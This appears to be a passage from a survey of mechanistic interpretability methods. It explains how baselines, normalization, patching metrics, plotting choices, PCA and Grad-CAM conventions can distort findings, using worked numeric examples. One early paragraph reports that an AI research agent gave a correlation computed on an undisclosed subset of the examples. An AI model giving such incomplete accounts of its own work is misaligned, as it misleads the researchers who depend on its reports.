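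The absence of retractions is weak evidence about how many errors there are, because much interpretability research appears on blogs and company websites, where authors can add a notice or change the text without any formal procedure. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that criticisms and failed replications are scattered over forum posts, social media threads and private messages, some of which may be deleted. They argue for a shared platform to keep such findings together.

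### Errors that surface when someone runs the code

The papers on the composition score and ROME both contained the correct formula, so a reader could not have found either bug from the paper alone. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested how much more a reviewer finds by running the code. They built an AI system that reads a report, runs its code and tries to reproduce the results, and applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research. Human experts checked the same work independently and found 87 problems. The system found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code.

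In one project, an AI research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the logits of a proposed circuit and those of the full model. Rerunning the analysis gave 0.72. The agent had used only a subset of the examples, which readers could not have known from the report alone.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this is not an error rate for the field. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, and the other ten were repositories written by people. Many of the failures were missing packages or code that crashed, which prevent a reviewer from checking a result but don't show that it is false. Bai and colleagues also scored strictly, running the system three times and counting a check as failed if it failed in any run.

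## Baselines, reference points and normalized scores

Two researchers can get different importance scores for the same component, even without a bug, because they chose different references. Each score is a difference from a reference, such as a black image or a prompt with one name swapped. Researchers often divide that difference by another one to get a percentage, so what counts as 0% and 100% depends on convention.

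### Shifting the input

Some programs store black pixels as 0 and white ones as 1, while others store black as −1 and white as 0. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed that this choice can change a saliency map without changing the network's behaviour. A neuron in the first layer computes w · x + b before its activation function. If every input moves by a vector s, changing the bias to b − w · s compensates exactly:

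w · (x + s) + (b − w · s) = w · x + b.

The outputs and the gradients stay the same. But some saliency methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and in a linear model this product changes from wᵢxᵢ to wᵢ(xᵢ + sᵢ). Here is an example with two pixels, one grey and one black:

| Encoding | Image | Network | Output | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black 0, white 1 | (0.5, 0) | 2x₁ + 3x₂ | 1 | (1, 0) |
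| black −1, white 0 | (−0.5, −1) | 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5 | 1 | (−1, −3) |

The black pixel has no importance in the first row and the most in the second.

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in the first encoding, adjusted its biases for the second, and compared the maps. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop gave identical maps for both networks, while gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, but not when it was zero.

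A baseline of zeros is a black picture in the first encoding and a white one in the second. In the example, integrated gradients with the white baseline gives −1 and −3. These correctly add up to −4, because the network outputs 1 for the image and 5 for a white picture. One map therefore shows how each pixel contributes to the change in output from a black picture, and the other shows the same for a white picture.

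The researchers then shifted the inputs by a pattern instead of a constant. They calculated a shift that made gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat as the explanation for a digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared with integrated gradients, whether the baseline was black or zero. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from how the data vary, gave the same map as before.

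These tests shifted the images but kept the baseline a uniform colour. If the analyst shifts the baseline x′ by the same pattern s, then (x + s) − (x′ + s) = x − x′, and integrated gradients gives the original map, so the method is safe against a shift that the analyst knows about. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalizing the data could also undo their shifts, but not every transformation. They built the misleading maps deliberately, and no published claim is known to be false because of this problem. They also warn that a cat is easy to spot in a picture, whereas a similar distortion in audio or text could go unnoticed.

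### Patching scores above 100% and below 0%

Activation patching needs two reference points. In an example from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, inserts one activation saved from the clean run, and computes

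(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Each term is usually a logit difference, here the logit of *Paris* minus that of *Rome*. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

| Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −25% |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 125% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 500% |

In the second row, the patched component pushes the model further towards *Rome*. In the third row, one component seems to do more than the whole prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen when researchers patch only part of an activation. If an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. Suppose the whole activation changes the logit difference by 4, and its two parts contribute +6 and −2. The first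 part alone then scores 150% of the whole. A part scores above 100% when the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction, so such a score doesn't show that the part isolates a concept more cleanly.

Some methods learn which part of an activation to patch, and many are trained in a way that rewards larger effects, which favours parts that have a larger effect than the whole activation. A 2024 study reported 109.8% for a learned sentiment direction, on a scale where patching the whole activation gives 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews, and patching it moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained such directions to match the network's own effect instead of maximizing it.

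The 500% in the fourth row has a different cause. The model barely distinguishes the two prompts, so a change of half a logit is divided by only 0.1.

Small denominators also distort scores for circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a task. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measured how far faithfulness was from 1 for individual sentences in which GPT-2 Small had to choose between singular and plural verbs. For one sentence, the distance was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 as they added more. Such extreme values usually occurred where the full model's effect, the denominator, was close to zero. Without the division,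 the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences, so the extreme scores are poor evidence of a bad circuit.

The order of averaging and dividing matters when the full model's logit difference is near zero on some prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 1. Averaging first gives a score of 7/8.01 = 87%. Dividing first gives 75%, 75% and 10,000%, which average 3,383%.

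Averaging before dividing works well unless the average denominator is close to zero. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) checks for this by randomly resampling the prompts, and the average denominator stayed positive in every resample. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) divides separately for each example, leaves scores outside the 0–100% range as they are, and reports that no denominator was below 0.000001. This check rules out division by zero but not inflated scores, because a change of 0.1 with a denominator of 0.001 still gives a score of 10,000%.

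### Components that probability hides

Researchers can also measure the effect of a patch by the probability of the right token. When that probability is already low, components that lower the token's logit are hard to see. If the probability is 0.01 and a component lowers the logit by 2, the probability falls to 0.0014, a change of less than 0.01. If the probability is 0.5, the same component lowers it to 0.12, a change of 0.38. The logit difference falls by 2 in both cases.

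Zhang and Nanda found a real case in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with *Mary*. Wang and colleagues had identified this circuit of attention heads. Its "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, while two "negative name movers", heads 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer, then head), lower the right name's score.

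Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second *John* to *Mary*, so that the right answer became *John*. They then patched each head and counted it as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They detected both negative heads using the logit difference, but missed 11.10 using probability. The corrupted prompt gave *Mary* an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The cutoff was −0.027, and 11.10 scored −0.022. When they used three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability of *Mary* was 0.0005. They then missed both negative heads using probability, but the logit difference could still reveal them.

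Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference, which also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. But it ignores all other tokens, so a patch that raises the logit of *Mary* by 2 relative to *John* gets the same score whether the model gives the two names 90% of the probability or almost none. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the difference between the two tokens' probabilities for tasks where raw logits can mislead. That measure lies between −1 and 1, but it can hide negative components when both probabilities are small.

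### How to corrupt the prompt

Researchers can add random noise to a word's vector instead of swapping the word for a similar one. Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and saw the largest effects in the early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

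The metric changed which token seemed to matter. The table gives the total effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens had more effect than the last one.

Meng and colleagues had also patched several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that, in that original setting, this made the peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The height of the peak therefore depends on a convention. Zhang and Nanda don't call the original finding an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping words gave the sharper peak.

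One reason to prefer swapping tokens over adding noise is that noise can put the model in a state that never occurs with ordinary text. On normal IOI prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, and head 0.10, which normally helps with the task, seemed to harm it.

The corruption method and the metric also affected which heads were detected. The S-inhibition heads in the table steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

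| Corruption | Metric | Name movers (of 3) | S-inhibition heads (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | probability | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Noise | probability | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Swapped name | logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Noise | logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Every head that Zhang and Nanda detected, across metrics and corruption methods, belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had published, but no combination found the whole circuit. Whether they found the missing name movers also depended on which words they corrupted. When they changed the first *John* and *Mary* instead, almost every technique found all three name movers.

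### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable settings:

- **Heads or connections.** Wang and colleagues had replaced the whole output of each head outside the circuit. Replacing only the connections outside it gave substantially higher scores.
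- **Replacement values.** They had used average activations over prompts with unrelated names. Activations from a single such prompt gave lower scores.
- **Positions.** They had kept each head only at the tokens where the circuit needs it. Replacing activations at every token position also lowered the scores.

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The combination that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with separate connections and specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. Scores also rose with the number of prompts averaged, and were higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause than when it came second.

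Dividing before averaging also raised the score, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual prompts. The 87% therefore depends on a convention, even though the heads in the circuit are relevant to the task.

The choice of replacement values can change a model's score even when everything in the model is replaced. In a task where Pythia 2.8B has to name an athlete's sport, replacing everything with averages left about 33% accuracy, as expected from guessing among three sports. Replacing everything with activations from an athlete in a different sport left 0%, because these activations carry evidence for a wrong answer. The published circuit for this task also scored 0% with the second method. Miller and colleagues say this doesn't refute the original claim, which was about where the model recalls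 the fact, not about a complete circuit.

They found a clearer reversal in tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the algorithm inside was known. One model calculates what share of the letters so far are *x*. One of its connections passes on only the position of each letter. Replacing this connection's activation with zeros removes the position information, so the connection seems necessary. Replacing it with the activation from another text has no effect, because the positions are the same in both texts.

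In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding methods on such models, and none fully recovered the "true" circuit. But they had defined the true circuit by replacing activations with zeros, while the methods replaced them with activations from other texts. Miller and colleagues used activations from other texts for both and adapted two of the methods to score connections. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly, so the earlier failure depended on the mismatch between conventions. The right replacement depends on the question. Zeros suit a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, while averages suit one who takes that decision for granted.

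### Benchmarks with fixed reference points

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give every prompt a fixed corrupted partner, so that all methods face the same comparison. They measure m, the logit difference, and define faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where "empty" means that they replace every component. This moves the zero point. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the circuit has 2.4. The formula behind the 87% gives 2.4/3 = 80%. The benchmark's formula gives 85% if the empty circuit has a logit difference of −1, but 70% if it has +1.

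Mueller and colleagues also separate two aims that researchers had often mixed. CPR is the average of f over circuits of different sizes. Higher is better, so it rewards finding components that help with the task. CMD is the average distance between f and 1, where lower is better, and it rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. If half of a method's circuits have f = 1.5 and the other half have f = 0.5, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect copy of the model, but CMD is 0.5.

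Leaving out negative components can push CPR far above 1. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for one gradient-based method on the IOI task in Gemma 2 2B, compared with a CMD of 0.69 for random circuits. The method's two scores must come from different selections of connections, because an average f of 3.20 means an average distance from 1 of at least 2.20. Neither selection is therefore best on both metrics.

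*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding negative components. These components have large effects, so they enter the circuit early and lower f. The objection is partly valid, because a low f shows that a small circuit behaves differently from the model but does not mean that its components are unimportant.

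One test in the benchmark does not use the ratio. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known circuit and measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. The best method did so 81% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores.

### Different settings, different circuits

Fixed settings make methods comparable, but a circuit may still change under other settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. When they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset, the average overlap was 0.561. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

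Changing the analysis settings could have a larger effect. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to continue a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt. Two versions of the same method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, yet the circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively. In GPT-2 Small, changing the strength of the noise used to corrupt the prompts also changed the circuit.

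A connection's estimated effect can also be positive on some prompts and negative on others. One team in the shared task kept only connections whose sign stayed the same when they resampled the data, and combined this with new rules for selecting connections. The combined method's CMD on the IOI task was between 0.01 and 0.04 in four models. But its CMD was 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where an ordinary gradient-based method scored 0.14.

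Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, including the metric and the replacement values. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and where most of it lay in the model. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Of the statements, 47.9% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 43.6% mainly in late layers.

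The metric mattered more than any other choice, but holding it constant only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Circuit size explained much of the rest. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone still differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the circuits contain some information about the model. But they are not just different descriptions of one mechanism, because they succeeded on different prompts, with hardly more agreement than chance.

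These percentages depend on which combinations Mahale included. Each of the four metrics started with a quarter of the combinations, but after a threshold rule removed more than half of them, one metric accounted for 52% of those that remained. The study also covers only one task in one small model.

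## What plots hide or create

To plot a measurement, a researcher has to choose which numbers to draw, which examples to show and what range the colours cover. Each choice can change what a reader concludes from the figure, even though the network stays the same.

### Attention weights without vector lengths

An attention heatmap shows how strongly each token attends to every other. The weights for one token add up to 1, so it is natural to read them as shares of the information that a head moves. But the head's output for that token is a weighted sum of vectors,

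y = Σⱼ αⱼ · f(xⱼ), where f(x) = W_O(W_V x + b_V),

and the heatmap shows only the weights α. Suppose one token gets a weight of 0.8 and its vector f(x) has a length of 0.1. It then adds a vector of length 0.08 to the output. Another token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 adds 0.4, which is five times as much for a quarter of the attention.

Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT's attention heads put large weights on commas, periods and two artificial tokens, one that opens the text and one that separates passages. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues ran the same 992 Wikipedia texts through the model and multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it scales. They found that these tokens generally contributed little despite their large weights. For the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so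 vectors given more weight tended to be shorter. The correlation was −0.34 for the opening token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

Clark and colleagues had already suspected that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to move, partly because changing those attention weights barely affected BERT's predictions. The separator's short vectors support this. The heatmap is less misleading for ordinary words, since their vector lengths in an average head varied by only about 22% around the mean.

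In machine translation, the claim that attention yields only noisy word matches depended on what researchers chose to plot. To find which German word a translation model matched with each English word, several groups picked the one with the largest attention weight, and found the matches noisy. Kobayashi and colleagues picked the word with the longest weighted vector instead, and the matches became more accurate.

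Elhage and colleagues apply the same idea in their diagrams by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector. They give a similar reason, that heads use certain tokens as a resting position. For example, an induction head that finds no earlier copy of the current token attends to the start of the text and does nothing.

Elhage and colleagues measure the length of the value vector before W_O multiplies it, while Kobayashi and colleagues measure it afterward. The length before W_O is partly arbitrary. Suppose the value vectors of two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the first row of W_V by 10 and dividing the first column of W_O by 10 makes the first token's value vector ten times as long, but the second token's value vector and the head's output stay the same. This change doesn't affect the length after W_O. Moving the value biases into one bias for the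 layer, as TransformerLens can do, does affect it. If a token's own part of the vector is −1.9 and the bias is 2, the length is 0.1 with the bias and 1.9 without it.

A vector's length also doesn't show its direction. Two contributions of length 0.4 cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector may have little effect on the logits that a researcher cares about.

### The ten strongest examples

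Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for what they call neuron 221, which is one entry of BERT's final vector for the opening token. The top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Researchers who each looked at only one of these collections would have reached clear but different explanations of the same neuron.

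To find out how common this is, they took 624,712 sentences from four collections and asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Both found none | They disagreed |
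|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators were therefore not just inventing patterns, although some found them far more readily than others. But the patterns depended on the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

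Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences from different collections lie in separate regions, and within each region similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore often come from one cluster and resemble each other, even when the direction is unrelated to their topic. The simplex plots of nonsense words had a related weakness, because they showed the same words that were used to determine the axes.

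Sampling the whole range of activations can show whether a neuron tracks a topic or whether its top examples share that topic only because they lie close together in activation space. Suppose a neuron's top ten sentences are all about songs, and a researcher sorts 100,000 sentences by activation into five equal groups. If sentences about songs make up 2% of every group, the neuron doesn't track songs. If their share rises from 1% in the lowest group to 2%, 4%, 7% and 12% in the others, the neuron is related to songs throughout its range.

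Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a test like this with 915 common tokens. For each neuron and token, they checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups. Five numbers in random order would do so 1.7% of the time (2/5!). Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs passed. Only 1.9% passed in all four collections, but by chance that would happen about once in 13 million pairs, so some directions do have a consistent meaning. The tokens that passed most often were words such as "can", "is" and "are", which a person reading top examples would hardly notice. For neuron 275, the word "quick" became steadily rarer among the Quora questions as the activation rose, which a list of the strongest examples cannot show.

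No published claim is known to be false because of this hazard. The interpretations that failed came from the team's own pilot experiments. The team studied the last layer of one model and looked only informally at two earlier layers. The same doubt applies to any tool that shows only a feature's top examples from one collection of text.

### Curves that principal components draw from noise

Researchers also plot how a network changes during training, or how its activations change from layer to layer. These changes trace paths through thousands of dimensions or more, so researchers usually plot only the first two principal components. If the plot shows a smooth curve, the network appears to be following a plan.

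Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this method does to a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a random direction. With many steps and many more dimensions, component k accounts for a share of

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. After t of n steps, the walk's position along component k is proportional to

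(1/k) · cos(πkt/n).

| Part of the walk completed | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Second component | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every step in the path was random, yet the two components form a parabola when plotted against each other. A reader could easily and wrongly conclude that one property of the network changes steadily while another falls and then recovers.

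The curve appears because the steps of a random walk in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If every step has length 1, two points 4 steps apart are at a distance of about √4 = 2, and two points 100 steps apart are at a distance of about 10. These distances depend only on the number of steps, so they are nearly the same for every such walk, and so are the principal components, which depend only on the distances. Points close in time are close in space, so the direction of greatest variance puts the points in order of time. *The purposeful drunkard*, a post on LessWrong, shows the effect growing with the number of dimensions, from a walk in 5 dimensions that looks random to one in 500 that sweeps from left to right in a clean arc.

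Dyer and Kording (2023) report in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that Shinn found another source of wave-shaped components besides random walks. Shinn showed the same year that smooth signals also produce them if the signals are shifted copies of each other in time or space, and called them "phantom oscillations". Most things neuroscientists record change gradually, so very different data can give similar components.

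Hao Li and colleagues correctly observed in 2018 that most of the variance in a network's path through weight space lies in the first two principal components. This is weak evidence that training takes place in very few dimensions, because a random walk also has 76% of its variance in its first two. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, over 150,000 training steps. Its plotted paths strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component held even more of the variance, especially near the end of training. The two researchers take this difference as a sign that the network also drifts in a consistent direction.

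*The purposeful drunkard* gives a first-hand account of being misled by this effect. Its writer and Nina Panickssery were exploring the weights around those of a trained network by taking small noisy steps. Every other measurement suggested that the process had settled down, but the first two components traced a striking curve. They concluded that the process must still be drifting in some hidden direction, and he warned other researchers about it. He tried the same plot on a random walk only later. The work was unpublished, so no false claim entered the literature. He has also seen people interpret plots of activations across layers as showing one behaviour that builds up with depth and another that peaks in the middle. The parabola would lead to exactly this interpretation.

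Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, show how to use such a plot more safely. They trained small transformers to predict numbers from a few examples in the prompt. The number of underlying rules in the training data was either fixed for each model, at between 1 and 32,768, or unlimited. Models trained on an intermediate number of rules first approached a general method that works for new rules, then specialized in the rules they had seen. In the plot, their paths bend towards the general method and then away.

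They warn that the method alone can produce a bend like this, and say they trust this one only because a separate measurement agrees with it. The error on new rules was lowest at step 14,700 for the model with 128 rules and at step 34,400 for the model with 512, and the turning points of the second component matched these minima. If the projection alone had produced the bends, there would be no obvious reason for them to match the error in both models.

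The choice of checkpoints also affected the curves. Carroll and colleagues had saved some checkpoints at equal intervals and others at intervals that grew during training. Using only the equally spaced ones gave noticeably different curves, because principal component analysis gives every checkpoint equal weight and the equally spaced set has fewer from early training.

A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* argues that researchers shouldn't dismiss every curve of this shape. If a process develops in stages, the curve's turning points may line up with them. The commenter says this seems to hold in some systems but that the proof is unfinished.

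Other recent claims might be affected, though nobody has shown that they are. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2024) follows texts through the layers of language models and reports that their paths cluster along a curved, low-dimensional surface. Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, much like a step in a random walk. Comparing the paths with random walks that have the same step sizes would show how much of that shape is particular to the model.

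In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), language models read sequences that trace paths through a grid, a ring or a hexagonal pattern. Plots of the activations' principal components reproduce these shapes, and the paper gives a mathematical argument that the plots represent the pattern faithfully. However, if neighbouring points on a ring have similar vectors and similarity depends only on the distance around it, the leading components are normally a sine and a cosine, which draw a circle. The plot is then good evidence that neighbours have similar vectors, but not of how the model uses them.

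Projections can also hide a difference. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) plots six steps of reasoning that a model carries out in vectors instead of words. For COCONUT, one of two models, the average paths for correct and incorrect answers nearly coincide, and the paper concludes that linear principal component analysis can't separate them. The vectors could still differ in directions the plot leaves out. Suppose the vectors for correct and incorrect answers differ by 1 along a direction in which vectors otherwise vary by only 0.1, while they vary by 10 along two other directions. The plot would show only those two directions, and the groups would overlap completely, although a classifier with access to all the directions could separate them almost perfectly.

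### Colour and axis ranges

Dividing a saliency map by its own maximum hides how large its scores were, and the same happens in any figure whose panels have separate colour scales.

| Panel | Effects on a logit | Colour strength, own maximum | Colour strength, shared maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| B | 0.02 and 0.01 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.005 and 0.0025 |

When two panels have separate scales, they can look identical even if the effects in panel A are 200 times as large as those in panel B. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes this problem for saliency maps and recommends one scale for the whole set. The paper sets the top of that scale at the 99th percentile of all scores, instead of the maximum, to limit the influence of extreme pixels. On a shared scale, however, panel B looks blank, and readers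 can't tell an effect of 0.02 from none. Printing each panel's largest value next to it avoids both problems.

Values beyond either end of a colour scale get the same colour as that end, so on a scale from 0 to 1, scores of 1 and 5 look the same. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), which deals with how to draw saliency maps for people, treats both ends of the range as settings the designer controls.

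Another common method also moves the zero point. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) gives the formula for min–max scaling:

(score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

Min-max scaling turns scores of −1, 0 and 3 into 0, 0.25 and 1, and scores of 2, 3 and 6 into the same values. The two maps therefore look identical, although only the first has a part that counts against the prediction. The paper's own statistical test accounts for the scaling, but someone who only looks at the picture can't.

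Min–max scaling of single images also means that, unless all its scores are equal, every map reaches full strength somewhere, even if the network has never learned what the map is supposed to show. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method that shows where a concept appears in an image, therefore uses scaling limits set for each concept, and compares them with limits set for each image. In one of its tests, a network had not reliably learned to recognize a tag with the letter Z, and the maps for this tag located it hardly better than chance. Scaling each image separately would still make these maps reach full strength somewhere.

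A bar chart can exaggerate differences when its axis doesn't start at zero. If two models score 90% and 92% and a bar chart starts at 89%, the second bar is three times as tall as the first.

Interactive dashboards that highlight words by the activation of sparse autoencoder features must also use either separate or shared scales. No published error from 2025 or 2026 appears to have come from such a display, so this too is only a potential source of error.

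### Negative values and the ReLU in Grad-CAM

A colour map that runs from white to red has no colour for negative values, so software has to clip them to zero or drop their signs. The dispute over absolute values in saliency maps concerned the second option. Grad-CAM, one of the methods that passed the test with random weights, clips them as part of its definition:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ).

Here Aₖ is the activation of feature k at each position in a convolutional layer, and αₖ is the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to those activations. Suppose two features have α = 1 and α = −2. At three positions, the first has activations of 3, 1 and 0, and the second has 0, 1 and 2. The sums of αₖAₖ are 3, −1 and −4, so after the ReLU the map shows 3, 0 and 0. The third position has the largest sum in magnitude, and it is evidence against the class, but on the map it looks the same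 as irrelevant background.

The original paper, *Grad-CAM* (2016), uses the ReLU because it aimed to locate the object that the network named, and negative values tended to mark places where the network confused several classes. Leaving out the ReLU increased the error in locating objects by 15.3%. The ReLU suits that purpose, but it is wrong for a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan lowered the network's score for a diagnosis.

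Researchers disagree about whether to apply the ReLU before or after summing the weighted activations. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) studies networks whose activations can be negative. If two features with weights of 1 have activations of 2 and −3, their sum is −1, which the ReLU changes to 0, so the map shows nothing. The paper proposes applying the ReLU to the activations before adding them, which gives 2. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) favors applying it after the sum, as in the original formula. It treats each value in the finished map as that position's total contribution to the output, and only the total shows whether the position helped or hurt.

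*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations named Grad-CAM use only the positive gradients to compute αₖ. If a feature's gradients at four positions are 3, −2, −2 and −1, the published formula gives α = −0.5, but these implementations give 0.75, so the feature counts for the class instead of against it. If a paper says only "we used Grad-CAM", readers can't tell which version produced the map.

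The ReLU can also leave a map completely blank. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) traces this to the averaging. In the example with four gradients, more activation at the first position would raise the logit, but the average gradient is negative. If the other features also have negative averages and no activation is negative, every sum is zero or less, and the ReLU sets the whole map to zero. Values just above zero are also a problem, because scaling them for display means dividing by a number close to zero. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this, but some of its Grad-CAM maps were still almost entirely dark.

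Blank maps can distort comparisons between methods. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which tests saliency maps on questions where the relevant objects are known, found that some Grad-CAM maps were zero everywhere and openly excluded them from the analysis. This is reasonable for judging the remaining maps, but the resulting score doesn't measure how often the method works. If 20 of 100 maps were blank and the other 80 averaged 0.9, the reported score would be 0.9, while scoring each blank map as 0 would give 0.72. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) deliberately clips every map by setting a fixed percentage of its lowest values to zero, and describes the result as cleaner and more focused on the object. If that percentage were 50, a map with half its scores at 0.49 and half at 0.51 would lose half its area. The cutoff would create a sharp edge between two halves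 that the network treated almost alike.

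## Tests for dependence on a convention

Many of the problems described so far were found when someone repeated a calculation with a different convention. Anyone with access to a model's weights can do this deliberately, without knowing in advance which convention matters.

### Changing the weights but not the outputs

1. Write the claim as a number, and state which values would make the claim false.
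2. List the function-preserving transformations that the architecture allows, such as sign flips for tanh neurons, rescalings for ReLU neurons, or rotations of the residual stream once the gain of an RMSNorm is folded in.
3. Apply each transformation to a copy of the model, and run the copy and the original on many inputs to confirm that the outputs match.
4. Recompute the number on every copy with the same code.
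5. Report the lowest and highest values, and whether the conclusion changed.

In step 3, rounding changes the logits slightly. In Sweeney's tests, these changes were tiny compared with those caused by sign flips that the architecture does not allow.

As an example, take the claim "neuron 2 matters more than neuron 1" for the network

y = 4 · relu(x₁) + relu(3x₂)

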